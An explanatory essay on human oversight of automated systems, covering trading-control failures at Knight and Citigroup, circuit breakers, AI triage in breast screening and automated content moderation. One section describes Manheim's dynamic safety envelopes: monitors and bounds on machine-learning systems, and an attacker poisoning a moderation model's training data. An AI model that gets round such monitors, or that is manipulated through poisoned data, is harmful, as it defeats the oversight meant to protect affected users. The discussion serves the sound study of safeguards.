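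On the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. The first went out at 8:01, which gave staff almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it could do any damage. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, the eighth server was still running Power Peg. The old code kept sending child orders for 212 parent orders that Knight had received before the opening, because it no longer had a counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That is around 1,500 trades a second, so spending 10 seconds reviewing each one would have required about 15,000 people working at once. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares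 that it mostly did not have.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building when the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. They left the router connected while they looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A stop switch would have needed a rule for using it, such as disconnecting first and diagnosing afterwards.

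Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected that limit to the router. The table shows estimates of how soon various limits would have stopped the trading if they had been connected. The estimates assume that the total position of $6.65 billion grew evenly and that the loss was proportional to the position.

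| Limit on the total position | Time until orders stop | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| None connected | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The size of the limit mattered much less than the lack of a connection between it and the trading system. A broker of Knight's size could hardly stop all its trading whenever one account passed $2 million, because ordinary business might exceed that, but even a limit of $1 billion would have prevented 85% of the loss. A more precise control would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and could have stopped each parent order once it was filled. Knight's price limit did not help because it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening.

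When Knight had reviewed its controls to comply with the rule, it had mainly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after the market opened. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

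### Citigroup's 711 warnings

No person approved the orders that did the damage at Knight, but a trader at Citigroup's London business went through several checks before releasing a mistaken order on 2 May 2022. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

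The trader did check the total. The system normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but that morning the price feed was unavailable and the system used −1 as the price. The total was therefore shown as −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. Other fields had the correct value, but the trader did not look at them.

At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the "soft" warnings, and chose to override them without reading the full list. One of them concerned the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing feed it showed only that the value could not be found. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader may have approved the prompts out of habit, though the window was also so badly designed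 that a careful person might have missed the problem.

The hard limits did better. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks, reports that 65 of the 711 warnings were "hard" blocks, which no trader could override. They applied to single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and they stopped $248 billion of the basket. Other controls rejected another $7 billion and then suspended most of the orders that had begun to trade.

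Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. The average order in this basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so many orders were below the $2 billion limit for a single order even though the total was far too large. The equivalent desk in New York had introduced a limit on the whole basket in 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have stopped the entire sale. After the accident, Citigroup added it and also cut the limit for a single order to $250 million. The lower limit would not have been enough by itself, because 349 orders of just under $250 million could still add up to $87 billion.

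| Control on 2 May 2022 | Result |
|---|---|
| Soft warnings | The trader overrode them all |
| Hard limits on single orders | Stopped $248 billion |
| Hard limit on the whole basket | Missing in London |
| Suspension when a stock's price moved 15% | Suspended $2.4 billion of orders |
| Staff monitoring | Did not alert the trader |

The price limit in the table was originally 5%. Citigroup raised it to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, and did not review it again until after the accident. FINRA advises firms to make sure that temporarily changed limits return to their former values. The PRA also found that traders in another part of the business had changed a size limit 985 times in about a year without the required approval, so it was not a hard limit in practice.

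The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about very large orders. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed a warning at 9:31, about twenty minutes after the trader noticed the mistake from a separate risk report and cancelled the order.

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A European share index had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the bank lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total. The trading loss would probably have been far larger if the program had not been set to spread the sales over the day. Citigroup lost about $3.5 million a minute, a third of Knight's rate, and the slower pace gave the trader time to discover the error. A limit on speed can therefore help even when the person watching doesn't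 notice the problem at first.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Controls inside one firm cannot stop a fall in prices caused by many firms reacting to each other. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the futures and stock market regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

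At 2:32 pm a large investor began selling about $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts (75,000 of them) on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The investor set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. In a calm market, this limit would have kept the sales small relative to everyone else's. But as the market got worse, fast-trading firms bought some of the contracts and sold them on to one another. This raised the volume, and with it the limit, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

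By 2:45 few buyers were left. The futures price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds, and at 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. The large investor had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts before the pause and kept selling until about 2:51, while prices recovered. Because the original seller had not stopped, this suggests that the pause brought buyers back. But this is only one case, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the pause.

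The shares of individual companies had no such pause and went on falling. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Stopping protected each firm, but so many buyers left the market at once that some orders met only placeholder quotes, at prices nobody had expected to trade at. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from those just before the fall.

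The cause of the crash is still disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty. The case for a pause does not depend on his role, because a pause has to work whatever causes prices to fall.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

The US already had a market-wide halt in 2010, but it was not triggered because the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and the first threshold was 10%. Regulators and exchanges then lowered the thresholds, based them on the S&P 500 and added price bands for individual stocks. The main US limits are now as follows.

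| Limit | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Price band for shares of large companies priced above $3 | 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price is stuck at its edge for 15 seconds |
| Price band for most other shares priced above $3 | 10% above or below that average | The same |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
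| Market-wide halt, level 2 | 13% fall | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | 20% fall | Trading ends for the day |

A price band moves with the market, so a stock can still lose a third of its value in a day if it falls gradually, but one mistaken order can't cause that drop in a few seconds. The market-wide thresholds stay fixed during the day, so everyone knows how far away they are.

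Bands and halts can also fail when their data is wrong, as Citigroup's control did when a price feed was missing. On 3 June 2024 a software fault in a shared price-data system produced wrong bands for some stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange's screens showed shares in Berkshire Hathaway, worth more than $600,000 each, at $185. The exchange paused trading in the affected stocks and cancelled the mistaken Berkshire trades.

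Regulators wrote the bands and market-wide halts for the regular session, from 9:30 am to 4 pm. But in December 2025 Nasdaq applied to trade shares 23 hours a day on weekdays, and it planned to start in the second half of 2026. Overnight sessions need their own limits because they are outside the hours the current rules were written for, and they are likely to have fewer buyers and fewer staff watching.

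### Whether halts calm markets

Supporters of halts argue that they give people time to find out whether bad news is real, and give buyers time to raise money and return. But traders who know that a halt is near may try to sell before trading stops, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The US market-wide trading halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The market did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rule, but the pattern fits their conclusion. On 4 April 2025, after the announcement of new US tariffs, the S&P 500 fell by about 6% without a rush of selling as it neared the 7% threshold.

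China had the opposite experience in January 2016. Its new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening, and the second less than two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule after four days of use. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so the rule was not the only cause of the fall. But the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, which leaves more room for prices to settle.

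A halt can also cause trouble in markets that remain open. The Bank of England said pauses in CME trading may have amplified the pound's sudden fall in October 2016, according to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*. Dealers in the currency itself use futures prices as a guide, and may be unwilling to quote a price when futures trading pauses. Similarly, on 24 August 2015, price bands in the US stock market caused 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds, and dealers struggled to value funds that held the halted shares.

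The length of a halt also matters. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee reviewing the 2010 crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if a big piece of news broke. Five seconds is enough for programs to place new orders, but not for a person to read a news report. The evidence therefore supports short pauses for sudden falls with no news behind them. It is weaker for long halts when investors have a real reason to sell, and the Chinese case is a strong warning against setting thresholds close together.

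### Dynamic safety envelopes

Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, proposed using such limits for machine-learning systems that act too quickly for people to supervise. A safety envelope is a set of bounds within which the system may act freely. Manheim shared Bainbridge's objection to slowing a machine down so people can check it, but thought the failures of machine learning still made some human involvement necessary.

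The strongest limits come with a proof that they work. For example, a self-driving car can keep far enough behind the car in front to stop even if that car brakes as hard as possible. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the rear car takes 1 second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car needs 30 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 105 metres to stop and the front car needs 30²/(2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres, so a gap of about 49 metres is enough. The proof doesn't depend on how the car's software makes decisions, but it is possible only because engineers know the physics of braking.

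Manheim regarded a stock market's circuit breaker as a simpler and weaker version, because its thresholds do not come from a model of how the market behaves. His dynamic envelope lies between the two. Automated monitors look for changes in the system's surroundings, and people adjust the bounds in response, at a pace they can manage. His example is a program that bans accounts for spreading propaganda. An attacker might feed it misleading messages to teach it to ban innocent users. A monitor that detected an unusual shift in the messages could stop the program or keep the new data out of its training until someone had reviewed the data. The envelope might also limit which accounts the program could suspend without human review. A regulator or an industry group could set the bounds, so that no one would have to trust the company running the system to set them.

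Manheim offered this as a stopgap and did not claim it would make a system fully safe. He knew of no existing system of this kind and reported no experiment. Citigroup's price limit is a useful test of the idea because people did adjust it when conditions changed, but they loosened it in a crisis and then forgot about it for two years. A dynamic envelope would need an expiry date on every loosened bound, so that the bound tightens again unless someone renews the change.

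The harder problem is knowing in advance which quantity to limit. Knight had limits on prices but did not compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The large seller in 2010 limited its share of the volume but should also have limited the price or the pace. Citigroup limited each order in London but not the whole basket. These firms missed the quantity that mattered even though money and shares are easy to count and add up.

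Many other automated decisions have no such unit. The operator of Manheim's propaganda filter could cap the number of accounts it bans in an hour, which would limit the damage from a fault that would otherwise ban thousands of people. But an attacker who wanted to silence one journalist would need only one ban, which the cap would allow.

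## Breast screening with uncertain cases sent to radiologists

A cap on the total number of errors would do little for a woman whose cancer is missed, just as it would do little for that journalist, so breast screening needs a good decision on every image. Screening has time for human review, but it fails the staffing condition. A mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) can wait some days for a radiologist, and a surge of referred cases only lengthens the queue.

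European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries have too few breast radiologists to keep this up. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about 2,270 second readings, or 45 hours of a radiologist's time at 50 examinations an hour. Nearly all of that time goes on images that the first radiologist had already judged correctly, so a machine that could pick out the doubtful ones would save most of it.

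### Deferral and Chow's rule

Deferral is a rule for sending a case to a person instead of having a machine decide it. Health Imaging describes a program from the Berlin company Vara that refers a mammogram to a radiologist whenever it cannot rule out cancer with enough confidence. Its developers tested it on about 1.2 million past examinations.

The standard rule for when to refer comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on programs that recognise printed characters and published it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, a machine refers a case when the expected cost of its own best decision is higher than the cost of referral. For a mammogram, let p be the probability of cancer, M the cost of missing one, F the cost of recalling a healthy woman for more tests, and R the cost of a human reading. Clearing the image costs p × M on average, and recalling the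 woman costs (1 − p) × F. The machine should therefore refer the image when

min(p × M, (1 − p) × F) > R

or, equivalently, when p lies between R/M and 1 − R/F.

Suppose a missed cancer costs $20,000, an unnecessary recall $500 and a radiologist's reading $6. These figures are invented, and a real health service might value a missed cancer far higher. At these costs, the machine clears images with a cancer probability below 0.03%, recalls women without a radiologist's reading when the probability is above 98.8%, and refers all other cases to a radiologist. The table applies these costs to the cancer rates that Lång and colleagues found at different machine scores in a Swedish trial.

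| Machine's score | Cancers found | Average cost of clearing | Average cost of recalling | Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 6 in 30,464 | $4 | $500 | Clear |
| 8 and 9 | 30 in 6,351 | $94 | $498 | Refer |
| 10 | 208 in 2,875 | $1,447 | $464 | Refer |
| Highest 1% (part of 10) | 136 in 490 | $5,551 | $361 | Refer |

Even among the highest 1%, radiologists found no cancer in nearly three out of four women, so a $6 reading that catches false alarms is well worth the cost. The choice at the low end is much closer. If a missed cancer costs $40,000 instead of $20,000, clearing costs about $8 per image, more than a reading, so the rule refers the whole group. Setting the threshold requires putting a value on a missed cancer, and people will reasonably disagree about that value.

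This simple version also assumes that radiologists make no mistakes. In the trial, radiologists reading the 30,464 images with scores of 1 to 7 found the six cancers but also raised 253 false alarms. At $6 a reading and $500 a false alarm, that comes to about $309,000, or $52,000 for each cancer found, compared with about $30,000 if the readers had been perfect. Radiologists also recalled some of these women because they had reported a symptom such as a lump, information that a program examining only images would not have. A clinic that cleared images automatically would need another way to identify women with symptoms.

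### When the machine is confidently wrong

Chow's rule relies on the machine's estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose a tumour is plainly visible but looks unlike those in the machine's training data, and the machine estimates the probability of cancer at 1 in 10,000. With the costs above, clearing the image has an expected cost of $2, so the machine clears it. No radiologist sees the image, because the rule refers only cases that are uncertain according to the machine's estimate.

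A Norwegian study shows how often this might happen. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* ran a commercial program on images that two radiologists had already read. The 70% of examinations that the program scored lowest contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers (1.8%) that radiologists had found at screening. In 12 of those 107, both radiologists had rated the image above 2 on a five-point scale of suspicion, so the signs were noticeable at the time.

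The same 70% also contained 625 of 1,812 interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Deferral is useful only where a person is likely to see something the machine does not, and the radiologists had cleared these women too, so sending the images to the radiologists would not have helped.

A change in the images can also shift all of the machine's estimates at once. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers first tested Google's program on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. They then ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and had to reset the threshold because the data had shifted.

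### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on using software to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in southwest Sweden (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

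This leaves less to the software than deferral in Chow's sense, because at least one radiologist read every image. Transpara only determined how many readings each image received, and never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. The radiologists also saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could display marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the images without them. Their instructions were to recall women with scores in the highest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

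In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, after two years of follow-up. The table combines results from the two papers. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

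| | With Transpara | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. At 50 readings an hour, the 48,444 readings avoided would have taken about 970 hours. However, the researchers did not time the readings, and checking the program's marks may add a little time.

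Finding more cancers is not always better, because some would never have harmed the woman and she may be harmed by unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ (had not spread into surrounding tissue). The number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not rise. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive (100 against 67). There were also more of some dangerous types, such as triple-negative cancers (16 against 6). Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

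The researchers set out to show that the rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher with the new method than with the old one. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method met that goal. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging (2026) presented the 12% as a reduction. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel called it non-significant. The panel's description is better because chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

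The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the Transpara group and 93 in the control group. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the Transpara group, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The other 65 or so may be cancers that the next screening would have found, or cancers that would never have caused trouble. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. The next round of screening could help to distinguish them, because if the extra cancers were ones found early, that round should find fewer cancers in the Transpara group than in the control group.

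The radiologists were clearly willing to overrule the program, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest 1% of scores, despite the instruction. Lång and colleagues also took the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that automation bias had done no harm, but that rate only reflects bias towards recall. A low score might also lead a radiologist to dismiss a real tumour, which would later appear as an interval cancer. The interval results are reassuring about the group as a whole, though Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may rely on such a program more as they get used to it. Low-scoring images also make it hard to stay alert, because a radiologist sees about one cancer in 5,000 images with scores of 1 to 7, compared with one in 14 at a score of 10.

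The trial used one reading centre, one make of X-ray machine and one AI program, and most of its radiologists were experienced. It also tested the scores, the marks and the single readings together, so it cannot show which of them accounted for the extra cancers detected. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, finds good support for using AI as a second reader in programmes that test it locally and monitor it, but lists a randomised trial in a second health system among the priorities for further research.

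### Clearing images without a radiologist

Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, images with scores of 1 to 7 accounted for about two-thirds of the readings in the Transpara group and six of the 244 cancers detected there. An obvious next step is for radiologists to stop reading these images.

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, tested this in the AITIC trial, in which Transpara cleared the images it classed as low-risk and radiologists read the remaining third or so. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, this reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, and so did not meet the trial's requirement that it be no worse than before. The increase amounts to about seven more recalls for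 each extra cancer found, slightly fewer than the average recalls per cancer found under the old method.

According to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, two radiologists also read every examination in AITIC. This protected the women and allowed a direct comparison, but the results do not show how the method would perform in a clinic where nobody looks at the cleared images.

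Researchers disagree about how much of radiologists' work AI should take over. A Swedish study from 2023 found that AI alone did about as well as two radiologists, and its senior author told the news site AuntMinnie that AI could now replace some of their readings. AJMC reported a more cautious view from Gommers, who thought the MASAI results could justify using AI to relieve radiologists but not to replace them.

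In the Norwegian data, clearing the 70% of examinations that the program rated least suspicious would have saved about 1.4 million readings and missed 107 cancers that radiologists had found. That is one missed cancer for every 13,300 readings saved, or 266 hours of work. The 3% of examinations rated most suspicious included 344 interval cancers. If radiologists spent some of the saved time looking more closely at those examinations, they might find more cancers than the clearing would miss. Nobody knows how many they would find, because the radiologists who first read the images had not found enough reason to diagnose cancer.

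The legal objection is that responsibility becomes unclear. Lång and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to a radiologist meets established medical and legal requirements, while the position of a program that reads alone is uncertain. If a program clears a woman who has a visible tumour, the fault could lie with its manufacturer, the hospital, or whoever set the threshold. Having one radiologist look at each low-risk image formally makes that radiologist responsible. But a doctor who must answer for the one cancer in 5,000 images that a program has called low-risk is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

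Trust is a separate problem. A programme that finds more cancers overall is better for women as a group, but this is little comfort to a woman whose tumour the software missed but two radiologists would have seen. Women may also assume that a person looks at their images, so a programme ought to tell them if this is no longer true.

Mistakes would also be slow to emerge, because a missed cancer might take two years to cause symptoms. Radiologists could check a random sample of cleared images, but even a doubling of the machine's error rate could pass unnoticed, because at the Norwegian rate 10,000 cleared images would contain only one or two cancers that radiologists could find. A clinic could instead test the program regularly on stored images of known cancers, although that would not reveal types of error missing from the collection.

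### Whether a person and a machine together do better

MASAI had no group in which Transpara worked alone. It therefore shows that radiologists with Transpara did better than pairs of radiologists, but not that they did better than Transpara would have done alone. People often assume that the combination must be best because radiologists and Transpara can catch each other's mistakes.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone. But on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

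The average combines two different results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73% and people 55%, but people with the AI's help reached only 69%, apparently because they could not tell when to trust it.

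These findings apply only partly to deferral. The results varied widely between experiments, and in nearly all of them a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Very few divided the work beforehand, as Chow's rule does. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI systems have improved a lot since then, so adding a person probably now makes results worse on more tasks.

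In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, a machine's advice helps by giving a person new information, but it can also hurt by leading them to weigh the evidence badly. They study one such mistake, correlation neglect, in which a person treats the machine's advice as independent of what they already know.

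Suppose that 1% of women have cancer and that a certain shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the probability to about 9%. If the machine flags the image because of the same shadow, the flag adds no information. But a radiologist who counts it as new evidence multiplies the odds by ten again and arrives at about 50%.

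The best way to combine a person and a machine as the machine improves depends on how much their information overlaps. With little overlap, even a weak machine helps. With moderate overlap, a weak machine's advice makes the person's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold the advice until the machine is more accurate. With a lot of overlap, the advice never helps enough to justify giving it, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the machine alone. In all three cases, the machine alone does best once its accuracy passes a threshold, provided that people do not get better at using its advice. This result is derived from assumptions and does not establish where the threshold lies for mammograms. The threshold would also be higher for a radiologist who learned to discount the overlap.

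### The cost of the last gains in accuracy

Amin and colleagues study what happens as machines get better, but not what the improvement costs. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that a firm that wants to minimise its costs will often stop at a fairly good system and pay people to do the rest. An AI system usually becomes more accurate with more data and computing power, but each further gain requires a larger increase than the last.

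In a hypothetical example, a firm spends $2 million a year on a task, and each tenfold increase in spending on its AI system halves the share of work left to people.

| Work left to people | Annual cost of the system | Wages for the remaining work | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 100 firms share the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | $200,000 | $210,000 | $200,100 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $101,000 |
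| 2.5% | $1 million | $50,000 | $1.05 million | $60,000 |
| 1.25% | $10 million | $25,000 | $10.03 million | $125,000 |

A single firm does best by leaving 5% of the work to people. If 100 firms share the system, leaving 2.5% is cheapest, and reducing the human share further costs more than it saves.

Li and colleagues estimated the cost of automating 420 visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 experts and experiments on how accuracy rises with data and model size. They found that individual firms could worthwhile automate work accounting for about 11% of the wages paid for these tasks, mostly by automating part of a task. The share rose sharply when the whole economy could use one system. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a step towards full automation. This conclusion depends on the last gains in accuracy staying expensive. A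 firm that buys a general-purpose model already accurate enough for its task doesn't have to pay for those gains.

Breast screening is closer to the shared case, since clinics in Sweden and Spain have used the same program. That favours automating much of the reading, and low-risk images are the natural place to start because radiologists find so few cancers in them. The case for using radiologists is much stronger at a score of 10. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 2,875 had that score, and radiologists recalled only 416 of them, half of whom had cancer. A machine that recalled all 2,875 would have caused 2,459 more false alarms. The machine may therefore reach the point where it does better alone much earlier for some images than for others, even within one screening programme.

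## Content moderation with human review after the fact

Because social media companies can restore harmless posts removed by mistake, they let machines act on many posts at once and have people check some of those decisions later through appeals, samples or audits. This after-the-fact review suits content moderation, the enforcement of rules on what users may post, because waiting for a person also does harm. A video of a shooting can reach millions of viewers while it waits for review.

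### The number of automated decisions

The largest public count of moderation decisions comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). The Act requires online platforms to send users a "statement of reasons" for each restriction on their content or accounts, and to file a copy in a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. The 367 platforms that filed them marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. At thirty seconds per decision, reviewing every decision would take about 27,100 reviewers a day.

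Many of these statements concern goods for sale, since two of the three most common reasons given are unsafe or prohibited products and breaches of consumer information rules. For social media alone, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million statements from eight large platforms in the second half of 2025, or 3.4 million a day. The table combines some of those counts with the accuracy figures the platforms reported for their own automated systems. Precision is the share of a system's removals that were correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking content that it caught.

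| Platform | Statements | How the platform marked its decisions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | None fully automated | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | 98% | 94% |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partially automated | 96% | 93% |
| Instagram | 53 million | None fully automated | 97% | 73% |
| X | 0.2 million | Nearly all without automation | Over 99% | 99% |

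The third column partly reflects how companies fill in the form. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own transparency reports, yet marked no decision as fully automated. X claimed to have handled nearly all its cases by hand on the day users posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already reported the same mismatches, and new reporting templates did not remove them.

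Even an accurate database entry shows only part of how a post was moderated. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, explains that the database has one field for whether a machine found the content and another for whether a machine made the decision. If a program flags a post and a reviewer removes it, the detection is automated but the decision is not. "Partially automated" could describe a decision by a reviewer who studied the post for five minutes or by one who accepted the machine's suggestion in three seconds. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them "using automated detection technologies". That wording does not show how often a person made the final decision.

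None of these categories measures whether a decision was right. Platforms also file no statement for a post they leave up, so the database doesn't include what they missed. The accuracy figures help a little, but nobody outside the companies has checked them, and they are easy to misread. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, and a machine removes 520 of them along with 22 harmless ones. It has made 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy rounds to 100% even though it missed almost half of the posts that broke the rules. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' videos and nearly 100% for advertisements, but its accuracy figures for the two were too close to reveal that gap.

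### From automatic removal to outside review

A typical system uses a program to estimate how likely each new post is to break a rule. The program removes posts with very high scores at once, leaves up those with low scores, and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers, the same deferral by score as in breast screening. Language models can also shorten the review queue. According to TechRound, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in early 2025 that its models were taking posts out of the queue if they classified them as harmless with high confidence.

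Platforms publish little about how they order the queue. Facebook told reporters in 2020 that it considered how severe the possible violation was, how fast the post was spreading and how likely it was to break the rules. A simple version multiplies the three:

priority = chance of a violation × harm per view × expected further views

A post that is 90% likely to be a mild insult, with a harm of 1 per view and 200 views to come, has a priority of 180 (0.9 × 1 × 200). A post that is only 10% likely to incite violence, with a harm of 20 per view and 50,000 views to come, has a priority of 100,000. Reviewers see the second post first, although it is probably harmless. This order is sensible for limiting harm, but it doesn't help a user whose post the machine has already removed. That post has no views to come, so its priority is zero, and a person reviews it only if the user complains.

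The DSA gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) states that users appealed 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

A user who loses a moderation dispute with a platform can go to an outside dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one that covers six platforms and lets users submit cases for free. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. In the roughly 2,900 cases where its staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The figure was 52% for content the platform had removed and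 63% for content it had left up. People bring the cases they think they can win, so these rates are a poor measure of how often platforms are wrong in general.

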